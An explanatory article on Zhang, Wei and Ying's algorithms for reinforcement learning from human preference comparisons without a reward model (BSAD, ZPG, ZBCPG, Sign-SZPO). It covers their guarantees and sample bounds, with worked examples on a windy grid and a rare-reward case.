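# Zhang and Ying's algorithms for learning from human preferences without a reward model

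## What problem do these algorithms solve, and why leave out the reward model?

Qining Zhang and Lei Ying, with Honghao Wei on the first of three papers, showed that a program can learn to act from people's comparisons of its behaviour without first turning those comparisons into a numerical score. They also proved how much data this takes. In small problems, with a finite list of situations and choices, their algorithm BSAD (Batched Sequential Action Dueling) finds the best way to act exactly, with high probability. In large problems, their later algorithms, ZPG, ZBCPG and Sign-SZPO, adjust a way of acting until further small adjustments make almost no difference. This is a weaker result, because a very different way of acting may be much better.

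Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a reward, which is a number that grades what it did. For many tasks, nobody knows how to define that reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead uses people's judgements, most often about which of two attempts is better. Casper, Davies and colleagues wrote in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that RLHF had become the central method for fine-tuning large language models. Standard RLHF still needs a reward, so it estimates one from the judgements. Zhang and Ying ask whether that estimate is necessary.

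### The decision problem

These algorithms all address an episodic decision problem, in which each episode lasts H steps. At each step the learner observes the current state and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state, partly at random. When there are finitely many states and actions, S is the number of states and A is the number of actions.

In their experiments in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang and Ying (2024) place an agent, say a small robot, in the centre of a 5 by 5 grid. The robot makes 20 moves, each up, down, left or right. A wind reverses each move with probability 0.4, so a robot that chooses "up" lands on the square above with probability 0.6 and on the square below with probability 0.4.

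A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for each state and step. A trajectory, written τ, is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. Every trajectory has a reward r(τ), which the learner never sees. In textbook problems r(τ) is a sum of rewards earned step by step, but Zhang and Ying let it be any bounded function of the whole trajectory. The value of a policy, V(π), is the average reward of the trajectories it produces.

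Suppose the windy episode lasts only two steps, and a trajectory earns 2 if the robot finishes two squares above its start, 1 if it finishes where it began and 0 if it finishes two squares below. If the robot always chooses "up", these endings have probabilities 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16, so the policy's value is 0.36 × 2 + 0.48 × 1 = 1.20. Always choosing "down" is worse, with a value of 0.80. Yet if each policy runs once, the "down" run earns strictly more about 18 per cent of the time, because of the wind alone. Anyone who judges policies by comparing single trajectories can therefore prefer the worse policy, even if they judge every trajectory correctly.

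### One bit of feedback, and the link function

The learner submits two trajectories, τ0 and τ1, to an evaluator, who may be a person or another AI model. It receives only one bit, which is 1 if the evaluator prefers τ1 and 0 if the evaluator prefers τ0. The bit doesn't show how strong the preference is, and evaluators sometimes make mistakes.

To get from bits back to rewards one needs an assumption about how the two are related. The link function, σ, is that assumption. It converts the difference between two rewards into a probability:

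P(τ1 preferred to τ0) = σ(r(τ1) − r(τ0)).

Zhang and Ying require σ to equal 1/2 at zero and to rise strictly from there, so that equally good trajectories amount to a coin toss and a larger lead makes the better one a likelier choice. The usual link is the logistic function, which gives the Bradley-Terry model:

P(τ1 preferred to τ0) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(τ1) − r(τ0)))).

When the evaluator compares the robot's trajectories worth 2 and 1, the difference is 1, so the evaluator prefers the better one with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If the evaluator compares the trajectory worth 2 with the one worth 0, that probability rises to about 0.88.

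The BSAD paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024), omits the minus sign in this formula's exponent, which would give a trajectory with a one-point lead a 0.27 probability of being preferred. The error does not affect BSAD, which uses a different link. Its evaluator compares two batches of B trajectories each and always chooses the one with the higher average reward, so the link is a step from 0 to 1. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) prints the sign correctly and multiplies the reward difference by a constant γ that represents the evaluator's expertise. With γ = 3, a trajectory with a one-point lead is preferred 95 per cent of the time instead of 73, and as γ grows the curve approaches BSAD's step.

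The logistic curve is only one possible link function. One way to derive link functions, which Zhang and Ying take from social choice theory, is to assume that each person's liking for an option is a shared utility plus private noise. Gumbel noise gives the Bradley-Terry model, and normal noise gives the Probit model. Some links are not symmetric. Under the Weibull link in their experiments, a trajectory one point better wins with probability 0.75 when the evaluator sees it first and 0.71 when the evaluator sees it second.

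The choice matters because ZPG and ZBCPG need the formula for σ, which they invert to turn preference frequencies into reward differences. Sign-SZPO only needs σ to be increasing, smooth and symmetric between the two sides, with a positive slope at zero.

### The reward model and its faults

Standard RLHF starts from a partly trained policy, which for a chatbot is a language model trained on text. Evaluators compare pairs of its outputs. In a step called reward inference, a second network, the reward model, learns to assign scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, usually under the Bradley-Terry model. A reinforcement learning algorithm, typically Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then trains the policy to earn high scores from the reward model.

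The fitting step is ordinary statistics. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write its loss as the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the recorded comparisons. The loss on a single comparison is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred output one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if the model scores it one point lower.

The reward model is an extra network that stands in for human judges during policy training. Training samples an enormous number of outputs, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that collecting human judgements on them in real time would cost too much.

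A reward model can be a poor stand-in for human preferences. Zhang and Ying take most of their criticisms of reward models from a survey by Casper and colleagues, and their argument rests on four of them.

Overfitting is the plainest. The comparisons are finite and noisy, and a large network can learn their accidents along with the preferences behind them.

Distribution shift occurs because the reward model learns from the old policy's trajectories, and training then moves the policy towards different ones. If the robot's recorded trajectories never reached the top right corner, the model's score for that corner is a guess, and PPO will steer the robot there if the guess is high. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that good prediction on the original distribution does not guarantee good prediction on the one the optimised policy creates. In language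 models, the symptoms include repetitive or overlong answers that score well but that people dislike.

Misspecification means that the assumed form of the preferences is wrong, which more data will not fix. Casper and colleagues call the standard set-up doubly misspecified because a reward function may describe one person's values poorly, and a single reward function cannot describe many people who disagree. In the studies they cite, annotators agreed with one another or with the researchers only 63 to 77 per cent of the time.

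The last complaint is that several rewards can fit the same data. Some differences between these rewards are harmless. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every trajectory changes neither the preferences nor the best policy, and Rafailov and colleagues prove a version of this for language models. But rewards can also agree on every pair the evaluators saw and disagree elsewhere. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), comparisons determine reward differences only on the trajectories they cover. This is a problem because policy training goes beyond those trajectories.

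Leaving out the reward model does not solve all four problems equally. It leaves nothing to overfit in this way, and it largely removes distribution shift, since the new algorithms gather fresh comparisons on trajectories from the policies they are currently examining. But Casper and colleagues class both problems as tractable within ordinary RLHF, where the usual remedy is also to collect fresh comparisons periodically. Misspecification, which they class as fundamental, mostly remains, because Zhang and Ying still assume that each trajectory has one true reward and that all evaluators respond to it. Sign-SZPO makes real progress on one part of this problem by dropping the assumption of a known link function, but it keeps the shared reward. The new algorithms also need fresh comparisons throughout training, which using a reward model is meant to avoid.

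(A point of vocabulary: Casper and colleagues make the reward model part of their definition of RLHF, and on that definition Zhang and Ying's algorithms are not RLHF at all. Zhang and Ying use the term for any reinforcement learning from human preferences.)

### DPO, and two meanings of "model"

Zhang and Ying were not the first to do without a separate reward model. The best-known method that does so is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues. Its starting point is the goal that RLHF usually sets for a language model: earn a high reward while staying close to a reference policy π_ref, with a constant β that sets how strongly to penalise departures. For a prompt x and an answer a, the policy that best meets this goal has a closed form:

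π*(a|x) ∝ π_ref(a|x) · exp(r(x,a)/β).

Solving this for the reward gives r(x,a) = β log(π*(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) plus a term that depends only on x. That term cancels in the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the policy and the reference policy. DPO can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons, using the loss that would otherwise train the reward model.

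The closed form covers one-step problems, and later work extended it to problems whose transitions involve no chance. Zhang and Ying set out to handle problems like the windy grid, which take more than one step and have random transitions.

They also describe BSAD as "model-free", which can be mistaken for "without a reward model". In reinforcement learning, a model-free algorithm is one that does not estimate the transition probabilities, such as the wind's 0.4, whether or not it estimates rewards. Zhang and colleagues compare BSAD with two earlier algorithms. P2R combined with Q-learning is model-free but infers rewards from the comparisons, while PEPS estimates the transition probabilities without inferring rewards. BSAD, ZPG, ZBCPG and Sign-SZPO estimate neither rewards nor transition probabilities.

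### Three kinds of guarantee

"Provable" appears in the abstracts of all three papers, but the theorems prove different things.

The strongest possible result is the exact optimal policy, which gives the best action for every state and step. BSAD's main theorem shows that, for a finite problem that meets its conditions, the algorithm stops after a bounded number of episodes and returns this policy, except with a small probability of failure that the user sets in advance.

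A policy is nearly optimal if its value is within some tolerance ε of the best. Much of reinforcement learning theory guarantees only a nearly optimal policy, and so does BSAD when Zhang and colleagues extend it to discounted problems, where there is no fixed last step and later rewards count for less.

ZPG, ZBCPG and Sign-SZPO find a stationary policy, which is one where the gradient of the value is close to zero. The policy is a network with d adjustable parameters, and the gradient lists the slope of the value for each parameter. A stationary policy may not be the best one, because the slopes are close to zero at the top of a small hill or on a flat plain as well as at the top of the highest hill.

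A policy can count as stationary and still be far from good. Suppose a problem has one state, one step and two actions, worth 1 and 0. The policy chooses between them by the softmax formula, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its own parameter. If the policy takes the good action with probability p, the slopes of its expected reward in the two parameters are p(1 − p) and −p(1 − p). At p = 0.01, the squared length of the gradient is about 0.0002, so a policy that picks the wrong action 99 times in 100 would count as stationary at a tolerance of 0.001. Gradient ascent from an even mixture of the two actions would normally move away from such a policy, but the definition does not exclude it.

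The tolerances must also be converted between papers. Zhang and Ying bound the squared length of the gradient for ZPG and ZBCPG but the length itself for Sign-SZPO, so a tolerance of 0.01 in the earlier paper corresponds to 0.1 in the later one.

### The papers

- June 2024: *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, by Qining Zhang, Honghao Wei and Lei Ying, introduced BSAD. It appeared that year in the Reinforcement Learning Journal, which publishes the papers of the Reinforcement Learning Conference.
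- September 2024: *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, by Qining Zhang and Lei Ying, introduced ZPG (Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient) and its block-coordinate version, ZBCPG. It was a poster at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025.
- June 2025: *Sign-SZPO*, by Qining Zhang and Lei Ying, introduced the algorithm of that name. Its venue was the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Montréal in August 2026, with publication in volume 7 of the conference's journal.

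## How does duelling actions find the optimal policy, and how much data does it need?

BSAD works backwards through the episode. An action at the last step affects nothing later, so the learner can choose one by comparing actions directly. Once it knows what to do there, it can compare actions at the step before, and so on back to the start. Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of episodes this takes is polynomial in the size of the problem, assuming a judge who can average large batches of trajectories without error.

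### The algorithm

Suppose BSAD has settled every step after step h and is now working on step h.

1. **Explore.** From step 1 to step h − 1, the learner ignores preferences and heads for the states at step h that it has visited least. It gives itself an artificial reward for arriving at a state, which shrinks with each visit, and learns to collect that reward by a form of Q-learning (a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the future reward from each action in each state).
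2. **Duel.** At the state it reaches, the learner tests two actions. The champion is a random pick from the actions that could still plausibly match or beat every rival. The challenger is the rival with the highest plausible chance of beating the champion. The learner plays the champion on B visits to that state and the challenger on the next B, and each time it finishes the episode with the policy it has already found for the later steps.
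3. **Ask.** The judge sees both batches, from that state onwards, and names the one with the higher average reward. So 2B visits yield one bit.
4. **Stop.** For each pair of actions, the learner puts a confidence interval around the observed win rate, of half-width √(ι/N), where N is the number of duels between them and ι is a logarithmic factor. A state is settled when one action's lower bound reaches one half against every other action.
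5. **Step back.** When every state at step h has a winner, the learner records the winners and moves to step h − 1.

The rule for picking champion and challenger comes from *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2013). A duelling bandit is the one-state version of this problem, where the goal is to find the best of several options from noisy pairwise comparisons. BSAD runs a duelling bandit at each state and step, comparing batches instead of single outcomes.

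### Why the judge must see batches

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which single comparisons favour the wrong action. With R = 10, action 1 gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and a reward of 0.5 otherwise, for an average of 1.45. Action 2 always gives a reward of 1. Action 1 is better by 0.45 on average, but it wins only 10 per cent of single comparisons, because it must receive the reward of 10 to win. Collecting more of these comparisons would only make the learner more likely to choose action 2.

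If the judge compares averages over B trajectories, action 1 wins a small batch whenever at least one 10 appears, which has probability 1 − 0.9^B. This is 0.47 at B = 6 and 0.52 at B = 7, so seven is the smallest batch that favours the better action. Seven is a poor choice all the same, because a win rate of 52 per cent is hard to tell from a coin toss. The learner needs about ι divided by the squared distance from one half, in duels, and each duel uses 2B trajectories:

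| Batch size B | Chance that action 1 wins | Trajectories needed, in multiples of ι |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | settles on the wrong action |
| 4 | 34% | settles on the wrong action |
| 7 | 52% | 29,700 |
| 18 | 85% | 290 |
| 20 | 61% | 3,400 |
| 3,951 | almost 100% | 31,600 |

The dip at a batch size of 20 is real, because one trajectory worth 10 lifts the average above 1 in a batch of up to 18, but it takes two in a batch of 20.

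A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option with probability above one half, and duelling methods of this kind search for it. The example shows that the action with the highest average reward need not be the Condorcet winner. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) had already made this point with a policy that earns a reward of 1 a tenth of the time. That policy has a higher average reward than one that always earns 0.01, but loses to it in nine comparisons out of ten.

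There may also be no Condorcet winner. Suppose action X gives a reward of 2, 4 or 9, action Y gives 1, 6 or 8, and action Z gives 3, 5 or 7, each with equal chances. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with probability 5/9. Adding 0.1 to each of X's rewards makes X the best action on average, but Z still beats it.

Larger batches solve both problems because averages over many trajectories are close to the true values. By Lemma 1 of the BSAD paper, the optimal action is the Condorcet winner at every state if B is of order R²/Δ². Here Δ is the smallest value gap, meaning the least expected reward lost by taking a wrong action at any state and step and then acting optimally. One trajectory's reward can vary by up to R, so averaging over B trajectories reduces the noise to about R/√B, which must be smaller than Δ.

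The proof uses B = 8R²/Δ², at which the optimal action wins at least 98 per cent of duels. In the example, that comes to 3,951 trajectories per batch, although batches of 7 would be enough and batches of 18 would take far less data in total. The lemma is this conservative because it has to hold for every reward distribution with the same range and gap.

Batching solves this only if there is a true reward for the averages to approach. If people's preferences are themselves cyclic, no batch size helps. For that case, Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, look instead for the Borda winner, the option most likely to beat a randomly chosen opponent, which always exists.

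### How many episodes BSAD needs

Theorem 1, BSAD's guarantee of an exact optimal policy, assumes that B is large enough for the optimal action to be the Condorcet winner everywhere. It then holds with probability at least 1 − O(δ). With B set as in Lemma 1, the number of episodes is at most of order

S · A³ · H³ · R² · log(1/δ) / (Δ² · p²),

up to further logarithmic factors. S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps, R is the largest trajectory reward, and δ is the failure probability the user chooses. Certainty is cheap: cutting δ from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent only doubles log(1/δ).

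The visitation probability p measures how hard the most remote state is to reach. Each state and step has a policy that is most likely to be in that state at that step, and p is the smallest of these policies' probabilities of being there. If some state can be reached at best one time in a hundred, the factor 1/p² is 10,000.

The theorem's original form has B in place of R² and the probability gap in place of Δ. The probability gap is the optimal action's chance of winning a duel, minus one half. This form shows the trade-off in the table above, since with a larger B each duel needs more data but the gap is usually wider.

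The first of the proof's three parts shows that the algorithm is correct. With high probability, all the confidence intervals contain the true win rates at once. If they do, the winning actions at the last step are optimal. Duels one step earlier are then followed by optimal play, as the comparison requires, so their winners are optimal too. The same argument applies to each earlier step, back to step 1.

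Lemma 2 gives the number of visits to one state. The learner stops pairing two actions once their interval is narrower than the relevant probability gap, so each pair duels about log(1/δ)/gap² times. There are about A²/2 pairs and each duel takes 2B visits, so the total is about A² · B · log(1/δ)/gap² visits.

By Lemma 3, exploration needs at most about S · A · h² · n/p² episodes to visit a state n times at step h. Multiplying the bounds from the two lemmas gives a factor of A³, and summing h² over all the steps gives a factor of H³.

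The theorem gives an instance-dependent bound, so it depends on how hard the particular problem is. A worst-case bound is the same for every problem of a given size. For ordinary reinforcement learning, the worst-case bound is about SAH³/ε² episodes to get within ε of the best value, according to Steier (2026) in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that such guarantees describe the hardest environments and don't capture how difficult the others are.

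An instance-dependent bound is a great improvement when the best action is clearly better than the others, but it can be much worse when two actions are almost tied. With Δ = 0.001, the factor 1/Δ² is a million, even though the wrong action would be almost as good as the right one.

### Is learning from preferences "almost no harder"?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that RLHF is "almost no harder than classic RL", apart from a polynomial factor in A and H. They compare BSAD with MOCA, an algorithm from *Beyond No Regret* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2021). MOCA receives the reward at every step but is otherwise built much like BSAD. Both work backwards from the last step, treat each state as a separate bandit and direct exploration towards states that are still uncertain.

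The BSAD paper summarises MOCA's bound as S · A · H³ · log(1/δ)/(Δ² · p), so BSAD's bound is larger by a factor of A²R²/p. MOCA assumes rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, which makes R equal to H, and the H³ in its bound already allows for that range. If the grid robot could earn up to 1 on each of its 20 moves, with four actions and p = 0.1, the factor would be 16 × 400/0.1, or 64,000.

A factor of 64,000 is hard to call "almost no harder". The theorem does show that the two problems are alike in kind, because both bounds are polynomial and grow with 1/Δ² and log(1/δ). The factor compares two upper bounds, either of which may be loose, so it doesn't measure how much more data BSAD would actually use.

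Some of the excess probably comes from the method. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) describes procedures in which the number of duels is a sum over the winner's rivals, so it is roughly proportional to A, where Lemma 2 has A². A better duelling routine could therefore remove one factor of A. If the best policy reaches a state with probability p, it needs about n/p episodes to visit that state n times. MOCA's bound grows at that rate, so the second factor of 1/p also looks avoidable in principle.

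PEPS (Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search), the algorithm of Xu and colleagues, is more similar to BSAD because it also avoids reward inference. It too works backwards and duels actions at each state, but it compares single trajectories. This requires Xu and colleagues to assume that the better of two policies always wins more than half of single comparisons, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in value. The assumption fails in the rare-reward example when the judge is perfect. BSAD compares batches of trajectories so that the better policy wins more than half the time without this assumption about single comparisons.

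The bound for PEPS does not depend on p, because PEPS guarantees only a nearly optimal policy, and a mistake in a state that the learner hardly ever reaches barely lowers the policy's value. BSAD guarantees the optimal action in every state, so it has to visit even the most remote state many times. The leading term in the bound grows with S²A for PEPS and SA³ for BSAD, so neither is better for all problems. A closer comparison is difficult because Xu and colleagues count steps and treat the same state at two different steps as two states, while Zhang and colleagues count episodes.

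### What the theorem takes for granted

The most demanding assumption is that the judge can compare large batches of trajectories. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this should not be much harder than comparing single trajectories as long as the batches are "not unbearably large". A batch of 3,951 trajectories is surely too large by that standard, and the judge must compare two such batches to give each bit of feedback.

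Random mistakes by the judge do limited harm. Suppose the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, applied to the difference between batch averages. In the example, action 1's chance of winning a duel then approaches 61 per cent as batches grow, instead of 100 per cent, and the learner needs about 20 times as many duels. Systematic mistakes are worse because they can favour the wrong action. A judge who goes by the typical trajectory will prefer action 2 whenever batches are large, because nine in ten of action 1's trajectories are worse than action 2's.

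The user must also fix B in advance, and a safe choice depends on Δ, which nobody knows before learning. If B is too small, BSAD assigns high confidence to the wrong policy and stops without warning.

Another assumption is that one deterministic policy is best from every state at every step, however the learner got there. This holds whenever a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards for each step, but it can fail for the general trajectory rewards that BSAD allows. If the robot earns a reward only for visiting both the left and the right edge of the grid, the best move from the centre depends on which edge it has already visited. Zhang and colleagues note that without some such condition, learning may take on the order of A^H samples, which is about a trillion for four actions and 20 steps. Adding the history to the state restores the condition but makes S much larger.

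S must be finite and, in practice, small. BSAD keeps a table of duels for every state and settles a state only after at least 2B visits. This is infeasible for a language model, where each possible text so far is a state. Every listed state must also be reachable at every step, or p is zero and the algorithm never finishes. The windy grid does not meet this condition as it stands, because the robot always starts in the centre and the other 24 squares are unreachable at step 1. The user would have to list the reachable states for each step separately.

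BSAD can be extended in two ways with little extra work. If the learner sets δ = 1/n for a run of n episodes and then follows the policy BSAD returns, its regret (the total reward it loses compared with optimal play) grows only with log n. For discounted problems, BSAD divides the endless run into frames of fixed length and treats each as an episode, so the policy it finds is only ε-optimal.

### The simulation

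Zhang and colleagues tested BSAD on a problem built from the rare-reward example with R = 10. This problem has two steps and two possible starting states, with two actions in each state. The second step involves no choice, so the learner chooses among four policies.

BSAD settled on a wrong policy with B = 2 and B = 4, as expected from the arithmetic, because the better action wins only 19 per cent of duels at B = 2 and 34 per cent at B = 4. With larger batches, it found the optimal policy. As B grew further, the number of episodes needed fell and then rose again, in line with Theorem 1.

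BSAD did about as well as Q-learning, which is given the rewards, and better than P2R and REGIME, which infer rewards from preferences. It also did better than a batched version of PEPS at every exploration length tried. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to BSAD's stopping rule. Average running times on one processor were 171 milliseconds for BSAD, 179 for PEPS, 1,090 for Q-learning, 4,614 for REGIME and 5,898 for P2R.

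The judge in the simulation was a program that averaged rewards instantly and without error, so the running times leave out the human labour of comparing batches, which is likely to be the main expense in any real use. Four policies are also too few to show how BSAD scales with S, A or H, which is where its bound is weakest.

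## How can comparisons between two nearby policies show which way to improve?

When there are too many states for BSAD, ZPG instead adjusts the d parameters of a policy network. It changes them slightly in a random direction, evaluators compare the changed policy with the current one, and ZPG uses their votes to estimate how steeply the value rises or falls in that direction. Over many updates, these estimates replace the gradient.

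This is a zeroth-order gradient estimate, meaning that it uses only changes in a function's value, not derivatives. Ordinary zeroth-order methods can measure the value at each point. Preference feedback doesn't give these values, so ZPG infers the change in value from votes, while Sign-SZPO infers only whether the value went up or down.

### One update of ZPG

Each update has six steps:

1. Draw a random direction v of length 1 and add μv to the current parameters, where μ is the perturbation size. This gives the perturbed policy.
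2. Run both policies N times, to get N pairs of trajectories.
3. Show each pair to M evaluators and record the share who prefer the perturbed policy's trajectory.
4. Trim any share that is too close to 0 or 1.
5. Apply the inverse of the link function to each share, which turns it into an estimated reward gap.
6. Average the N gaps, multiply by (d/μ)v to get the gradient estimate, and move the parameters a small step along it.

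Suppose 600 of 1,000 evaluators prefer the perturbed policy's trajectory. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the inverse link is ln(p/(1 − p)), so the estimated gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A single pair is weak evidence about the two policies because either trajectory may have done well by chance, so ZPG averages over many pairs.

If the average gap is 0.02, with d = 100 and μ = 0.25, the gradient estimate is (100 / 0.25) × 0.02 = 8 times v. If the average were negative, ZPG would move the parameters the opposite way. Dividing by μ turns a change in value into a slope. Multiplying by d corrects for the fact that one random direction captures only part of the gradient. Over all directions, the slope along v, multiplied by v, averages to the gradient divided by d.

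The inverse link is infinite for unanimous votes, so Zhang and Ying trim each vote share to the range that reward gaps between −H and H would produce. They scale trajectory rewards to lie between 0 and H, so R = H and no true gap can exceed H in size.

### Why ZPG can compare single trajectories

In the rare-reward example, where BSAD needed batches, action 1 earns a reward of 10 a tenth of the time and 0.5 otherwise, while action 2 always earns 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, evaluators almost always prefer action 1 when it earns 10, and 38 per cent of them prefer it when it earns 0.5. Action 1 earns more on average but gets only 44 per cent of the votes overall.

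ZPG avoids this mistake by inverting the link function for each pair before averaging. This recovers the size of each win, which a count of wins leaves out. The estimated gaps are about 9 for a tenth of the pairs and −0.5 for the rest, so their average is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, the true difference in value.

The estimate needs many evaluators per pair. With only one, every share is 0 or 1, so all the trimmed gaps have the same size and their average has the same wrong sign as the pooled vote. With 1,000 evaluators and trimming that allows gaps of up to 10, the estimate averages about 0.51. In their experiments, Zhang and Ying trim shares at 0.001 and 0.999, which caps every gap at 6.9. With that trimming, the estimate would average only 0.24, though its sign would still be right.

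ZPG also depends on evaluators making mistakes. If every evaluator always chose the better trajectory, as BSAD assumes, each vote would be unanimous and would not show how much better that trajectory was, which ZPG needs to estimate.

### Why the perturbation cannot be tiny

A slope measured over a shorter distance is usually more accurate, so ordinary zeroth-order methods make μ very small. ZPG cannot do this because its estimated gaps are biased. Suppose the true share is 0.8, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39. Ten evaluators might give a share of 0.7 or 0.9. These shares average to 0.8, but the corresponding gaps are 0.85 and 2.20, which average to 1.52. Adding evaluators to each pair reduces this bias, but running more pairs does not remove it, because it is present in every pair.

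The factor d/μ then multiplies the bias. In the earlier example d/μ was 400, so a bias of 0.01 in the average gap would change the gradient estimate by 4, half its size. The same factor multiplies the random error that remains after averaging N pairs, and this error does not shrink as the two policies get closer.

But if μ is too large, the slope describes a wide neighbourhood rather than the current policy. Zhang and Ying balance these errors by setting μ² to the larger of 1/√M and H/√(dN), up to constants. For M = N = 1,000, d = 100 and H = 20, this gives μ of about 0.25.

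Zhang and Ying have to prove that the bias does not stop the policy from improving. Each update is expected to raise the value in proportion to the squared length of the gradient, but the bias can lower it in proportion to the length itself. They therefore treat long and short gradients separately. When the gradient is long, the gain outweighs the loss, and when it is short, the loss is small. Without this split, and with the usual tiny μ, the bound would contain a term of order √(T/M), and M would have to be much larger than the number of updates T.

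### What ZPG guarantees, and at what cost

The theorem assumes a known, strictly increasing link function whose inverse is not too steep over the range of possible shares. It also assumes that the value is a smooth function of the parameters, so that its slopes do not change abruptly, and that M is at least of order H². The expected squared length of the gradient, at a policy picked at random from those visited during training, is then at most of order

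Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N.

The first term is the error left after a finite number of updates, and it matches the best known rate for ordinary zeroth-order methods. The second comes from estimating each preference share with only M votes. The third comes from estimating each policy's value with only N trajectories.

To bring the total down to a tolerance ε, each term must be about ε. That requires T of order Hd/ε, M of order d⁴/ε² and N of order d³H²/ε², apart from a logarithm. Multiplying the three gives the number of votes:

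d⁸H³/ε⁵, times a logarithm of d/ε.

For d = 100, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 8 × 10²⁴ votes, ignoring constants and the logarithm. Each pair would need 10 billion evaluators, which is more than the world's population. A policy with 100 parameters is very small. The windy grid needs that many, one for each of four actions on 25 squares. Zhang and Ying used a billion votes on that grid, so the bound doesn't show how many votes ZPG needs in practice.

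Even this figure omits a factor of L² on the second term, where L is the steepness of the inverse link. The factor appears in the appendix but not in the theorem as stated. For the Bradley-Terry model with gaps between −H and H, L is e^H + 2 + e^(−H), which is about 485 million at H = 20. L is this large because a 20-point lead produces only about one dissenting vote in 485 million, and distinguishing it from a 19-point lead requires counting those votes.

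The appendix also uses L for the smoothness of the value function. If the two constants are kept separate, the steepness of the link appears once in the second term, so M must grow with the square of that steepness, or roughly e^(2H). At H = 20, that multiplies the number of votes by another 2 × 10¹⁷. The guarantee is therefore polynomial in H only if L is treated as a fixed constant, but L grows with H for the most common link function. The problem is much milder when gaps are small. If no gap exceeded 2 points, L would be below 10.

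The second term is probably too large for another reason. The proof bounds the bias by the typical size of the error in a gap, but errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

### Changing a few parameters at a time

Unlike ZPG, ZBCPG perturbs only K of the policy's d parameters at a time. It picks them at random and moves each up or down by μ/√K, so the whole change still has length μ. The update then changes only those K parameters. This saves memory, lets the user train a single layer of a network, and allows several machines to test different blocks of parameters at once. Zhang and Ying prove the same bound for ZBCPG as for ZPG.

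One formula in their paper multiplies ZBCPG's value difference by d/(Kμ), but the pseudocode and the proof use d/μ. The pseudocode is right because the direction already has length 1, so dividing by K again would make the estimate K times too small.

Either algorithm can also include the usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy. It can calculate the penalty from the policies' action probabilities, so evaluators only have to judge the trajectories.

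### Is inverting the link a form of reward inference?

ZPG uses votes to estimate differences between rewards, and a reward model is trained to capture the same differences, so whether ZPG really does without reward inference is open to question. Zhang and Ying come close to conceding that it doesn't in the Sign-SZPO paper, where they group ZPG with reward-model methods and DPO as methods that need the link function, and describe ZPG as recovering the reward difference between trajectories.

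In the ZPG paper, Zhang and Ying defend their method on the grounds that its estimates are local. A reward model has to approximate the reward across the whole problem, including for trajectories that nobody has compared. DPO, even when it collects fresh comparisons, relies on a formula that links the reward to the best policy across the whole problem. ZPG estimates the reward gap between two trajectories, uses it in one update and discards it.

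ZPG mostly avoids problems with distribution shift because it compares nearby policies. But it is as vulnerable to a wrong link function as a reward model is, since both use that function to convert votes into rewards. ZPG therefore infers reward differences, though it does not do "reward inference" in the usual sense of fitting a reward function.

### Sign-SZPO: using only the direction of the change

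A wrong link function can make ZPG update the policy in the wrong direction, although Zhang and Ying argue that ZPG still gets the sign of the value difference right and that only the length of its steps suffers. In the rare-reward example, suppose the evaluators are three times as sensitive to rewards as ZPG assumes (γ = 3). ZPG then estimates the loss of 0.5 as 1.5 and the win of 9 as 27, which it trims to 10. The average is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1.5 = −0.35, although the true difference is 0.45.

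Sign-SZPO chooses each update by majority vote, without inverting anything. It perturbs the parameters in a random direction v and collects N pairs of batches, each pair containing B trajectories from the current policy and B from the perturbed one. An evaluator picks the better batch in each pair. If the perturbed policy wins the majority of the N votes, Sign-SZPO moves the parameters along v. Otherwise, it moves them in the opposite direction.

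The size of the step does not depend on the size of the majority. The sign of the change is enough for progress because a small perturbation along v raises the value exactly when v points partly uphill. Choosing between v and −v by that sign therefore always gives a direction that points partly uphill. Sign-SZPO draws each of the d coordinates of v from a standard normal distribution, so v has a length of about √d, and its component along the gradient has an average size of about 0.8. With 100 parameters, v has a length of about 10 and is mostly sideways, but the sideways parts point in random directions and tend to cancel over many updates.

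The link function can be unknown because, when batches are large enough, any link that meets the conditions gives the better policy more than half the votes on average. Its shape only affects how many votes are needed for a reliable majority.

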